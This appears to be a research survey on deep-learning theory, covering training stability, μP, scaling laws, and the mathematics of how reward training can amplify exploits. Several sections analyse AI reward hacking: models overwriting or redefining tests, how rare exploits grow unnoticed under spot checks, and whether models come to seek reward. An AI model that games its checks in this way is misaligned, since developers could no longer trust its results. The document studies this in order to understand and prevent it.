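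These results don't all use "simple" in the same sense. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that the literature has several non-equivalent definitions, including one based on how rapidly a function varies, so anyone who already knows what a network learned can probably find a sense in which it was simple. Saxe and colleagues avoid this problem because they can compute the strength of each pattern from the data before training begins.

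### Training at the edge of stability

The learning rate raises a separate question, which is how large the steps can be before training goes wrong. A classic answer comes from a quadratic loss, the simplest kind of valley. If the loss is ½hx², where h is its curvature, each step of gradient descent gives

x(t+1) = (1 − ηh) x(t)

If h is greater than 2/η, the factor in brackets is below −1, so x jumps from one side of the valley to the other and lands further from the bottom each time. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a curvature of 20. A learning rate of 0.09 makes the factor −0.8, so the error shrinks. A learning rate of 0.11 makes it −1.2, and after ten steps the error is about six times its starting size.

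A real network's loss isn't quadratic and has a different curvature in each direction. Cohen and colleagues measured the largest curvature, which they call sharpness, while training networks with gradients computed on all the training data at once. Sharpness tended to keep rising until it reached 2/η, and then it hovered at or just above that value. In one network with a learning rate of 0.01, for which the limit is 200, the weights began to swing back and forth in the sharpest direction as soon as sharpness passed the limit. About 215 steps later the loss spiked. On a quadratic the loss would have kept growing without bound, but here it started falling again, unevenly, and training succeeded.

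Cohen and colleagues called this regime the edge of stability. When they lowered the learning rate partway through, which raises the limit, sharpness climbed again until it reached the new limit. They also tested momentum, a common variant of gradient descent that adds a fraction β of the previous step to the current one. On a quadratic, the usual form of momentum raises the limit to (2 + 2β)/η. With a learning rate of 0.01 and β of 0.9, the limit rises from 200 to 380. Sharpness levelled off at the calculated value for each β they tried. This is a demanding test because the formula comes from the quadratic case and has no constants to adjust to fit the networks.

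The limit can be derived, but the rise towards it was an observation, and Cohen and colleagues said they did not know why sharpness increases. In the two-layer linear network, for example, the sharpness for one pattern with equal weights in both layers is the larger of s − a and 3a − s. With a strength s of 4, it starts near 4, dips to 2 halfway and ends at 8, so a learning rate above 0.25 would be unstable at the solution. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) reports that real networks also typically show a short dip followed by a sustained rise, though similar curves can have different causes. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) finds that sharpness rises only if it starts below the level at which it would settle and the learning rate allows the increase.

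Theorists have had more success explaining why training does not diverge at the limit. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) constructed a simple function that behaves the same way and proved why its final sharpness is close to 2/η. For networks in general, Simon and colleagues point to work showing that the swings push the weights towards flatter regions. This effect comes from the third derivatives of the loss, which a quadratic approximation leaves out.

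Almost nobody trains large models on all their data at once, so it was unclear how far this applied to them. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) uses a substitute for sharpness that takes little compute, and reports the first evidence that sharpness rises in a model with 7 billion parameters. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026), Cai, Huang and colleagues paused the pretraining of language models with up to 787 million parameters, replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation and simulated further training at various learning rates. In one example, the approximation was stable at the actual learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times that rate, while real training did not diverge.

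To get that result, Cai and colleagues first had to remove the effect of directions in which the loss curves downwards. They found such directions in every run, and on a quadratic, downward curvature leads to divergence at any learning rate. With the effect removed, the edge of stability was common but not universal. It disappeared when the learning rate or the number of examples per step was small enough. The training rule can also matter. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* that the classical account does not capture Muon, a newer rule that developers increasingly use for language models.

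### From small models to large ones

Developers have to choose a learning rate before training, and trying dozens on a very large model takes too much compute. They would like to find a good value on a small model and reuse it on the large one, but this usually doesn't work because the best learning rate changes with the network's width, the number of neurons in each layer.

Part of the reason is how sums grow. A neuron adds up the signals from all n neurons in the layer before it, each multiplied by a weight. Before training, the weights are random, so positive and negative terms mostly cancel and the sum grows only as √n. Training changes the weights in a coordinated way, and the effects of those changes add up in proportion to n. If the width goes from 100 to 10,000, the random sum grows by a factor of 10 and the effect of the coordinated changes by a factor of 100. So a rule that keeps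 the starting signals at a sensible size will not do the same for the changes that training makes.

The maximal update parameterisation, or μP, adjusts both. Simon and colleagues describe its derivation, which writes the learning rate as

η = η₀ nᶜ

and asks which exponents c, together with similar exponents for the starting weights, allow useful training as n goes to infinity. Every choice under which training neither stalls nor blows up leads to one of two kinds of behaviour. In the "lazy" kind, the network's output changes but its internal activations hardly move. In the "rich" kind, the activations adapt to the data. μP is the scaling that preserves this adaptation at any width.

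Lazy networks are less realistic, but they are solvable and they bear on generalisation. Because their weights barely move, the effect of a training step on other inputs depends on a quantity that is fixed from the start, the gradient overlap:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

Here f(x) is the network's output for input x, and the gradients are with respect to the weights. A step that raises the output for x also raises it for x′ if the overlap is positive, and leaves it unchanged if the overlap is zero. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that language model fine-tuning happens close to this regime.

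μP works if the best training settings for a narrow network also suit a wider one. In experiments that Simon and colleagues reproduce from earlier work, the best learning rate for transformers fell as width increased under the usual training method but stayed nearly constant with μP. The theory doesn't fully explain this success, because it concerns infinite width and gives little indication of how quickly the best settings stop changing as real networks get wider. People also disagree about how much μP is used, and neither source cited here gives figures. Imbue, a company that supports this research, says in its announcement of the paper by Simon and colleagues that μP is now used in production-scale training of language models. *Quick Paper Review*, a critical blog post about the same paper, reports that engineers its author has spoken to have not found such theories useful for language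 models in practice.

### Scaling laws

The simplest scaling laws are power laws,

L = c N^(−α)

where N is the number of parameters (or the amount of training data or computation), and c and α are constants. If α is 0.1, a model ten times as large has a loss about 21% lower. Developers use these fitted laws to decide how to divide a computing budget. As Simon and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can yet calculate the exponents reliably for realistic networks before measuring them.

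Theorists have derived power laws in some simple models. For example, suppose the linear network is trained on data containing many patterns, with strengths 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The time needed to learn a pattern of strength s is roughly proportional to 1/s, so after training for time T the network has learned a number of patterns roughly proportional to T. Each pattern it hasn't learned adds ½s² to the loss. These contributions add up to a total roughly proportional to 1/T, so doubling the training time roughly halves the loss. Although the network learns each pattern suddenly, the loss curve looks smooth when there are enough patterns.

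If the strengths fall faster, as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the same rough calculation gives a loss proportional to T^(−3/2). The exponent changes with the data even though the network and training rule stay the same. In many proposed explanations of real scaling laws, the exponent also depends on the structure of the data, but there is evidence that architecture and training rule can affect it too.

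In this example, someone who saw only the smooth curve of total loss could forecast next month's loss accurately without knowing which pattern the network would learn next.

### Learning mechanics

Simon, Kunin and twelve co-authors argue that results like these are the beginnings of a single science, which they call learning mechanics. They present five lines of evidence: solvable models, limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws, methods for separating the effects of training settings, and regularities that recur across different systems. For example, some image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Language and vision models also seem to develop more similar internal representations as they improve, but the measured similarity depends heavily on the method of comparison.

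Simon and colleagues set seven requirements for the theory. It should be mathematical and fundamental, meaning that it starts from a description of the training process. It should make predictions that simple experiments can check. It should be comprehensive enough to cover training, internal representations and final weights together, while remaining intuitive and useful. They also want it to be "humble", meaning explicit about where it stops working.

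Learning mechanics is mostly limited to describing coarse statistics such as loss and sharpness, each of which summarises an entire network in one number, and it predicts typical behaviour more than worst cases. Physicists likewise predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. Simon and colleagues expect the theory to fail for many small or specially constructed networks.

Some sceptics doubt that such a theory is possible, because researchers have looked for one for decades. Simon and colleagues reply that the success of deep learning is recent, that large networks have given theorists new regularities to explain, and that other sciences also took decades to develop. Another objection is that solvable models are far simpler than language models. Simon and colleagues answer that partial theories can be useful before anyone has a complete one, and they give μP as an example.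 They also expect AI systems to help with the theory rather than make human theorists redundant, and they think people will need a theory they can understand to oversee those systems.

*Quick Paper Review* finds the case for some kind of theory stronger than the case that it will be broad or useful. The post argues that learning mechanics has mainly explained facts people already knew, and that people can also reach μP, its best application, by trial and error or from toy models. It adds that the programme doesn't try to work out which algorithm a particular network has learned.

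The complaint about known facts is only partly fair. The stability limits were derived from quadratic functions before Cohen and colleagues measured where sharpness levelled off in networks, and those measurements could have proved the limits wrong. The fact that μP can be derived from a simple model is also an odd objection, since simple derivations are the goal of learning mechanics. The doubt about usefulness is harder to answer. Predicting the loss and choosing a learning rate are real achievements, but they cover a small part of what people want to know about a frontier language model.

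One commenter on the review instead took this as a sign that the important complexity lies in the data, since theories of the learning process have become quite sophisticated but still explain little about frontier models. Writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but nobody has a principled way to establish this from the three tasks' loss functions alone. Without a theory of what tasks have in common, it is hard to predict how training on one will affect another.

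The reviewer objected that theorists in 2016 also had sophisticated mathematics that turned out to be of little use, and that the failure of one kind of theory is no reason to expect another to succeed. Generalisation also depends on the learner, since a rock learns nothing from any data. Simon and colleagues think both kinds of theory are necessary, and the linear network supports their view. The data determine how strong each pattern is, but whether the network learns strong patterns first depends on whether it has one layer or two.

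### What carries over to behaviour

These models help most with explaining the timing of a trained system's behaviour. In both the linear network and the parity experiments, the training curve has a long flat stretch before a rapid change, so a flat stretch doesn't mean that nothing is happening. The models can also suggest whether a sudden failure in training comes from too high a learning rate. They are not direct evidence about reward hacking, whose growth depends on how training from reward works.

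These models are much less informative about which goal or trait a system acquires. Suppose that solving problems correctly and getting programs past the tests earn the same reward throughout training. The prediction that the system will learn to pursue passing the tests relies on two premises, that networks learn simple things first and that passing the tests is the simpler aim. The first premise has some support, though not in every setting, but no measurement supports the second. Saxe and colleagues could calculate the strength of each pattern from the data before training, but nobody knows how to calculate a corresponding number for an aim.

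Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology. They treat a model's personality and goals as part of its psychology, the level they place furthest from their own theory.

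## What theory says reward training strengthens

Saxe and colleagues' linear networks learn from a fixed set of examples. In reinforcement learning, each policy update also changes the answers the next training step learns from. This is how a rare hack can grow. For simple systems, theorists can calculate how fast it grows and where it stops.

### The policy gradient

Suppose that a system gives answer a with probability π(a) and that the grader gives this answer the reward r(a). The average reward is

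J = Σ π(a) r(a)

To raise J, training needs its gradient with respect to the system's parameters. The rewards don't depend on the parameters, but the probabilities do, so

∇J = Σ r(a) ∇π(a)

This sum runs over every possible answer, and a language model has far too many to list. The way round the problem is the identity ∇π(a) = π(a) ∇ln π(a), which turns the sum into an average over answers that the system gives:

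∇J = Σ π(a) r(a) ∇ln π(a) = E[r(a) ∇ln π(a)]

This is the policy gradient. REINFORCE, the simplest training rule of this kind, estimates it by sampling some answers, finding the parameter changes that would make each one more likely, and weighting those changes by the answer's reward. For an answer made of many tokens, ln π(a) is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities, so every token in a rewarded answer gets the same credit whether or not it helped.

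Most versions subtract a baseline b from the reward. This leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and so

E[b ∇ln π(a)] = b ∇Σ π(a) = 0

The baseline makes the estimates less noisy. The difference r(a) − b is called the answer's advantage. When Qwen3-4B learned to overwrite its tests, the baseline was the average score of the 16 answers sampled for the same problem.

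### An exploit and an honest answer

Imagine a system with only two possible answers, an exploit with probability p and an honest attempt with probability 1 − p. On average the exploit scores Δ more. A softmax policy, the usual kind, gives the two answers adjustable scores z₁ and z₂ and sets

p = e^z₁ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂)

A small rise in z₁ raises p by p(1 − p) times as much, and each unit of p is worth Δ in reward. Gradient ascent with small steps therefore gives

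dz₁/dt = Δp(1 − p) and dz₂/dt = −Δp(1 − p)

and p itself changes at p(1 − p) times the difference between these rates:

dp/dt = 2Δp²(1 − p)²

While the exploit is rare, it grows in proportion to p². One factor of p is there because the system seldom samples the exploit. The other is there because a given rise in z₁ adds less to the probability of a rare answer than to that of a common one. Starting from p₀, the exploit reaches one half after

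t = [1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)] / (2Δ)

That is about 54/Δ units of time from a starting rate of 1% and 506/Δ from 0.1%. In the slower case, the exploit rate stays below 1% for the first 89% of that time, so a developer who occasionally checked a few dozen answers would probably notice nothing for most of the run.

A different update rule changes the forecast. The natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities, where the ordinary gradient measures how much it changes the scores. In this example it cancels one factor of p(1 − p), along with the 2, and leaves

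dp/dt = Δp(1 − p)

The exploit's probability now reaches one half after a time of 4.6/Δ if it starts at 1%, and 6.9/Δ if it starts at 0.1%. An exploit that starts out ten times rarer therefore takes about 50% longer to get there, compared with more than nine times as long before.

Developers of reasoning models often use another rule, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It takes the group's average as the baseline and also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out the effect when every reward is 0 or 1. If a share p of the answers succeeds, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), and the advantages become

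√((1 − p)/p) for a success and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a failure

At a success rate of 1%, a success has an advantage of about 9.9, compared with 0.99 before the division. GRPO thus strongly reinforces rare successes and strongly penalises rare failures. In the two-answer example, the division cancels Δ and gives dp/dt = 2[p(1 − p)]^(3/2).

This last formula assumes groups large enough to measure p. With 16 answers per group and an exploit rate of 0.1%, about 98% of groups contain no exploit. Every answer in such a group gets the same reward, so the group contributes nothing to the update. A lone exploit in a group of 16 has an advantage of √15, or about 3.9, whereas the formula assumes 32. The table gives the time to reach one half under each rule, with Δ equal to 1.

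| Update rule | From 1% | From 0.1% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 54 | 506 | 9.4 |
| Natural gradient | 4.6 | 6.9 | 1.5 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 9.8 | 32 | 3.2 |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 16 | 134 | 8 |

The ratios are more informative than the times because a developer can set a different learning rate for each rule. "Training reinforces whatever scores well" is true of all four rows, but a developer can't use it to judge whether an exploit at 0.1% is a much smaller worry than one at 1%.

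In all four rows, a higher starting rate brings an earlier takeover, other things being equal. Deng and colleagues found exceptions when they compared different models, whose weights may respond to the same reward at different speeds. The calculation also assumes that each answer's score can change independently, so it leaves out the gradient overlap between problems.

### A penalty for leaving the starting policy

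Developers often subtract a penalty that grows as the policy π moves away from the starting policy π₀. Training then tries to maximise

Σ π(a) r(a) − β Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π₀(a))

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This requires r(a) − β ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) to have the same value for every answer, and rearranging gives

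π(a) = π₀(a) e^(r(a)/β) / Z

Here Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimum multiplies each starting probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results.

Suppose an exploit starts with a probability of 0.1% and scores one point more than the alternative. With β = 0.1, its odds rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and its probability ends at 95.7%. With β = 0.2, the factor is e⁵, or about 148, and the probability ends at 12.9%. It ends at one half when β is about 0.145. A modest change in β therefore determines whether the system mostly cheats, even though β is not part of the reward or the model.

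The formula also implies that two answers with the same reward keep their starting ratio, so an exploit that passes the tests gains nothing on a correct solution that also passes. If a model starts out solving a problem honestly 20% of the time, exploiting the tests 0.1% of the time and otherwise failing, then with β = 0.1 it ends up with 99.5% honest solutions and 0.5% exploits. If it starts with only 0.01% honest solutions and the same rate of exploits, the exploit ends at about 87%. According to this calculation, exploits should become the main response on problems that the model can hardly ever solve. A real network can depart from this prediction, because gradient overlap may let a habit that is rewarded on hard problems displace honest solutions on easier ones.

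The optimum doesn't depend on the update rule as long as the reward stays fixed. GRPO breaks this condition, because its division by the standard deviation rescales the reward as the success rate changes. Mroueh therefore treats training as a series of rounds, each of which finds the best policy for the current scaling. The success rate after round n is

pₙ = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p₀)/p₀) exp(−1/(β√(pₙ₋₁(1 − pₙ₋₁) + ε))))

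where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With β = 1, the fixed reward would move a 0.1% exploit to just 0.27%. Under Mroueh's formula, if the exploit is the only way to pass, the first round alone takes it to practically 100%.

Real training is gentler, since it takes limited steps and estimates the success rate from small groups. Mroueh shows more generally that the success rate this process settles on is always higher than the starting one, and that approximate training stays close to it if the errors are small. Success here means that the checker accepts the answer. If the checker has a flaw like the one in the run_tests() experiment, the theorem guarantees that a larger share of answers will be accepted but doesn't determine how many of them are hacks.

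Some developers drop the penalty. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, explain that its purpose was to keep the policy close to answers on which a learned model of human preferences is accurate. They argue that a rule-based checker doesn't lose accuracy when the policy moves away from those answers, so training can do without the penalty and may perform better. This argument is reasonable for mathematics problems with known answers, but less convincing for code, where a checker can be right about every answer the starting model normally gives and wrong about the ones it learns to give. Mroueh cites earlier work in which models trained with automatically checkable constraints hacked them when the penalty was weak.

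### A worse policy that training cannot leave

These formulas don't guarantee that reward training will find the highest-scoring policy, however long it runs. McCracken, Daniels and colleagues (2020) give a small example in *A Study of Policy Gradient on a Class of Exactly Solvable Models*. An agent stands on a line of positions numbered 0 to 9 and steps left or right until it reaches an end. It loses a point for each step and earns nine points for reaching position 9. The agent can't see where it is, so its policy is a single number, the probability of stepping right.

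Starting from position 3, always stepping right beats always stepping left by six points. But an agent that at first steps at random loses points by wandering, and leaning slightly to the left gets it to the near end sooner. McCracken and colleagues found that, for starting positions 1, 2 and 3, an agent with a random initial policy is not guaranteed to reach the best policy. It may settle on going left, where every small change makes the score worse.

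McCracken and colleagues could count all the possible paths, so they calculated the exact probability that the agent ends up with the better policy, and how this depends on the learning rate. Simulations could only have estimated it. They respond to the usual complaint that solvable examples are too simple by arguing that simulations are just as tied to the particular example someone chose to simulate.

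### The RL perceptron

The two-answer system doesn't have to generalise. *The RL Perceptron* (Patel, Lee and colleagues, 2023) solves a model that does, because every input is new. A "student" receives a list of D random numbers x and chooses left or right by the sign of w · x, where w is its list of weights. A "teacher" of the same form, with fixed weights w*, defines the correct choice. The student makes T choices in each episode and gets no feedback on individual choices. In the basic version, it gets a reward at the end if all T were correct, and nothing otherwise.

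After a rewarded episode, the training rule changes the student's weights to strengthen its tendency to make the same choices. The rule is similar to REINFORCE but simpler, and simulations with REINFORCE itself showed the same qualitative patterns.

With hundreds of weights, following each one would be hopeless. Patel and colleagues showed that two numbers are enough when D is very large:

R = w · w* / D and Q = w · w / D

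R measures the student's alignment with the teacher, and Q is the squared length of the student's weights. Together they give the normalised overlap ρ = R/√Q, which is 0 for an untrained student and 1 for a perfect one. The probability of a single correct choice is

P = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π

and the alignment grows at the rate

dR/dα = (η/√(2π)) (1 + ρ) P^(T−1)

where η is the learning rate and α is the number of episodes divided by D. A second equation of the same kind describes Q.

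The last factor, P^(T−1), is the probability that the other choices in the episode were also right. An untrained student guesses, so P is one half. With 12 choices per episode, it earns a reward once in 4,096 episodes and learns very slowly. At an overlap of 0.5, P is two thirds and the student succeeds in 0.8% of episodes, and at 0.9 it succeeds in about 16%. Learning therefore has a long plateau followed by a rapid rise, and the plateau gets longer as T increases. Patel and colleagues simulated a student with 900 weights, and its learning closely followed the calculated course.

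Saxe and colleagues' networks also plateau, but because they have more than one layer. The student has only one layer and learns without a plateau when told the correct choice each time, so its delay comes from the scarcity of reward.

One remedy is to penalise failed episodes, which gives the student something to learn from at the start. This speeds up early learning, but a large penalty can create a second stable point where learning settles at poor accuracy. With 13 choices per episode, a student that starts out random will almost certainly end up there for some range of penalties. The model also supports starting with easy tasks. For the fastest learning, the number of choices per episode, T, should start small and grow as the student improves, while the learning rate should fall.

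Another remedy is a more lenient reward. Patel and colleagues rewarded the student for getting at least n of 13 choices right. Lowering n shortened the plateau but reduced the final accuracy, which they call a speed–accuracy trade-off. Accuracy fell because the training rule reinforces every choice in a rewarded episode, and a lenient standard rewards episodes that contain some wrong choices.

Patel and colleagues used two video games to test whether the trade-off also appears outside the model. In their version of Bossfight, the player can't defeat the enemy and has to survive for 100 steps by dodging left or right. They trained one group of agents with a single life (the strict condition) and another with four lives. When they tested both groups with one life, the strictly trained agents had learned more slowly but ended up performing better. Their weights also showed more emphasis on dodging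 projectiles.

The second game was Pong, with a deeper network. Agents had to keep the ball in play for 30, 50, 70 or 90 steps to earn the reward, and those with longer requirements learned more slowly. Training stopped before any group had reached its final accuracy, and by then the 90-step agents had not overtaken the others. Pong therefore supports the claim about speed but gives only weak evidence for the one about accuracy.

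The RL perceptron's least realistic assumption is that the student's choices have no effect on which input it gets next, since every input is a fresh random draw. That assumption fails in Bossfight, where a player who dodges left faces different projectiles from one who dodges right, but the trade-off still appeared. This is decent evidence that the qualitative result doesn't depend on the assumption. Patel and colleagues don't claim that the equations would predict the timing in a game, and this result is no evidence that they would.

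### Reaching the target before improving the path

In the RL perceptron every choice is alike, so the model can't show which part of a task a system learns first. Vastola and Rajan (2026) address this question in *Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target* with an agent that must intercept a moving target. At the start of each episode, the agent receives information about how the target will move and commits to a whole sequence of movements. Its reward depends on how close it ends up to the target, with a penalty for effort. Some versions also penalize it for being far from the target along the way.

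Vastola and Rajan trained the agent with REINFORCE and solved the equations for small learning rates. In the version with only an effort cost, the errors in the agent's movements split into two parts that shrink independently. The error in the final position shrinks as

e^(−η(α/T + g)τ)

and every other error shrinks as

e^(−η(α/T)τ)

where τ counts episodes, η is the learning rate, g is the weight on ending near the target, α is the weight on effort and T is the length of an episode. If α/T is 0.1 and g is 1, the final position improves eleven times as fast as anything else. By the time its error has fallen by 99%, the errors in the shape of the path have fallen by only 34%. The agent learns to reach its target first and learns to get there economically much later.

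The final position has this advantage because every movement in the sequence contributes to it, so a miss pushes all of them in the same direction. Vastola and Rajan point out that an agent trained by being shown the correct movement at each moment should learn the different parts at similar times, so the order of learning depends on the kind of training signal as well as the task.

The model supports the conclusion that reward-trained systems learn to get results before they learn to get them properly, but only when g is large. If g is small compared with α/T, the two rates are nearly equal and the order disappears. The reward also varies smoothly with distance, so the agent can learn which way to adjust even from a wild miss. Vastola and Rajan expect quite different behaviour if the agent earns a reward only when it gets close enough, which is more like how tests score a program. The equations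 also leave out the feedback that a player or a coding agent gets as it works, because the agent in the model commits to its movements in advance.

### Longer answers and deeper thought

In early 2025 DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a language model trained with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining. During training, the model's answers got longer, and it began to reconsider its reasoning in what DeepSeek called an "aha moment". Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) write in *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* that within days several groups had reported the same moment in much smaller models. Many people took the longer answers as a sign of deeper thought, and each replication seemed to confirm this.

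Liu and colleagues found another possible cause in the formula for GRPO. The policy gradient multiplies an answer's advantage by the sum of its tokens' gradients. GRPO, as published, also divides by the number of tokens in the answer:

push on each token = advantage / length

If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1 and 100 tokens, each token gets a push of −0.01. If it has 1,000 tokens, each gets −0.001. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, so long answers become relatively more common among the wrong ones. For correct answers, the effect is reversed and training favours short ones. A model that often fails can thus start to write longer answers without reasoning any better.

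The derivation of the policy gradient doesn't require dividing by the length of the text. Liu and colleagues also found this division in several popular implementations of an older rule, where the code didn't match the published formula. They suspect it came from pretraining software, in which all texts have the same length and dividing by it does no harm.

Their corrected rule, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), removes the division by length. It also removes the division by the standard deviation. That division gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, so a question with a 1% success rate has about five times the weight of one with a 50% success rate. When Liu and colleagues trained models with both rules, wrong answers kept getting longer under GRPO and stopped doing so under Dr. GRPO, while performance on reasoning problems held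 up. The derivation predicts this result, and the experiment could have contradicted it.

Two further observations count against the popular reading. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which already wrote phrases such as "Aha" and "wait" when Liu and colleagues gave it mathematics problems, so the habit can't have started with reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's answers contained self-reflection more often than the base model's, but the answers with self-reflection weren't necessarily more accurate.

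Other researchers have checked parts of the argument. If the lengthening comes from wrong answers, a model trained only on correct ones should write less. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports this pattern for a related fine-tuning method. Models trained on both correct and incorrect answers produced longer outputs than models trained only on correct ones.

The size of the bias's effect is less certain. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect on GRPO is small, because correct and incorrect answers contribute about equally to each update and pull in opposite directions. It finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a later variant. A small effect on GRPO is compatible with Liu and colleagues' result, since wrong answers can get longer while the average length of all answers changes little. The bias also doesn't explain every difference between training runs. *Dissecting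 Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on correct answers with training on incorrect ones, and found the same performance trends when it repeated the comparison with the corrected rule.

Liu and colleagues wrote only that the growth in length "may also be attributed" to the bias, and the evidence supports about that much. Longer reasoning may well help on some problems, in which case reward would favour it under either rule. But growing length is not good evidence of deeper thought unless the division has been removed from the rule. More replications with the same rule would not have revealed this, because they would all have shared the bias.

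### Does a trained system aim at reward?

People commonly describe reinforcement learning as teaching a system to maximise reward. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, thinks it is a mistake to infer from this that the system wants reward. A forum post, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, summarises his view that the premises needed for reward to become a system's target are too narrow to apply to powerful future systems. It also reports the essayist Gwern's objection that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do make reward the target.

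Turner defines a system that aims at reward as one that would reliably choose a high score over completing the task if it could have only one. For example, a coding model that aims at reward would overwrite the record of its score if it could, even if that left the program unwritten.

Turner's argument starts from the policy gradient, where the reward is only a multiplier that determines how strongly an update reinforces whatever produced the answer. If a model passed the tests because it thought about the program, the update strengthens thinking about programs. Nothing in the formula puts a representation of reward into the network, let alone a preference for reward.

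Training selects for systems that score well, but Turner argues that this need not produce systems that try to score well, because training selects just as strongly for everything else that accompanies a high score. If correct programs always pass and incorrect ones always fail, for example, the same training favours writing correct programs. He also argues that the theorems guaranteeing convergence to the highest-scoring policy do not apply here, because they assume that the system tries every action in every situation. The failures of McCracken and colleagues' agent support this point. It can fail to find the best policy on a line of ten positions, so there is little reason to assume that a language model will find the best one among all possible texts.

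The strongest argument against Turner is that a language model has already been trained on text about rewards, graders and cheating before reinforcement learning begins, whereas an agent with random weights starts with no concept of reward for training to reinforce. The language model may sometimes reason about what the grader will accept, and if that reasoning leads to higher scores, the policy gradient strengthens it as it would anything else that did so. Turner now accepts this and considers reward-seeking more likely than he used to, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

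In the two-answer calculation, let p be the share of answers in which the model works out what the grader will accept, and suppose that in the rest it works on the task. If the grader is accurate and both approaches succeed equally often, Δ is zero and the average update does not change p. Suppose instead that the grader has exploitable errors on 2% of problems, and that exploiting one earns an extra point. Then Δ is 0.02, and nothing in the equation stops p from rising. Under the ordinary gradient, p goes from 0.1% to 50% in about 25,000 units of time, compared with 506 for an exploit that works on every problem.

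Even so, the result doesn't show that training would favor reward-seeking over the alternatives. A narrow habit that exploits the same errors, such as always defining run_tests(), earns the same extra points and may start out more common. Reward-seeking has an advantage if training covers many kinds of task with many kinds of flaw, because attention to the grader earns reward on all of them, while each narrow habit earns it only on its own task. The same is true of any other general disposition that earns reward across tasks, including careful attention to the instructions.

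Turner's claim also covers only methods like REINFORCE, which adjust a policy directly. Some other systems learn to predict reward and then search for the actions with the highest predicted reward. Those systems are programmed to pursue predicted reward, so Gwern's description fits them much better. Part of the disagreement is about words, since a training algorithm can have reward as its target while the policy it produces has some other target or none.

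The forum post calls for proofs or, failing that, experiments that show when reward becomes the target. For policy gradient methods, a proof would need premises about how often the particular model already reasons about its score and how much higher the particular grader scores it when it does. A developer could estimate the difference in score by looking for flaws in the grader. Estimating how often the model reasons about its score is harder, because whether a model mentions reward in its written reasoning doesn't reliably show whether reward is guiding it.

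## Theorems about imperfect rewards

Theorists have made more progress on whether a policy can score higher on the proxy while doing worse by the designers' standard than on what a trained system aims at, which is a harder question. They express the designers' standard as a second reward function, the true reward, which is not used in training.

### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

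J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

where J is a policy's average total reward. Suppose policies A, B and C score 1, 2 and 3 on the proxy and 1, 2 and 0 in truth. Moving from A to B improves both scores. Moving from B to C raises the proxy from 2 to 3 and lowers the true reward from 2 to 0, so the rewards are hackable. If A and B were the only policies available, they would not be.

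Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point under the true reward. If the proxy reward gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom but none for the kitchen, no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If the proxy gives a point only for the attic, cleaning just the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms (1 to 0) but lower on the true reward (1 to 2).

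Even the proxy that rewards cleaning two rooms is hackable once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the kitchen, every day, gets a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. A robot that cleans only the attic, on one day in ten, averages 0.1 on both, so it does better on the proxy and worse on the true reward. This happens because the proxy gives the same reward for cleaning the kitchen as for doing nothing, so even a small chance of cleaning the attic earns more.

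The general theorem applies when the available policies include an open set, which is a set where any small enough change to a policy's action probabilities gives another policy in the set. The policies that give every action some positive probability form an open set. Skalse and colleagues prove that, under this condition, a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same score. The proof assumes finitely many situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action.

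The result still applies when bad policies are excluded, because the policies within any fixed margin of the best proxy score also contain an open set. It applies to nearly deterministic policies for the same reason. Whether it applies to neural networks is less clear. A network usually has far fewer parameters than there are situations it could face, so it can't adjust its behaviour in each one independently, and the policies it can represent need not contain an open set. Skalse and colleagues show that the result holds for some infinite sets without an open subset and fails for others.

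A more encouraging theorem holds for finite sets of policies, although its original version omitted a condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) supplies. The condition concerns a policy's visit counts, which record how often it takes each action in each situation, with less weight on later visits. If the visit counts of a finite set of policies don't all lie on one line, every true reward has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it.

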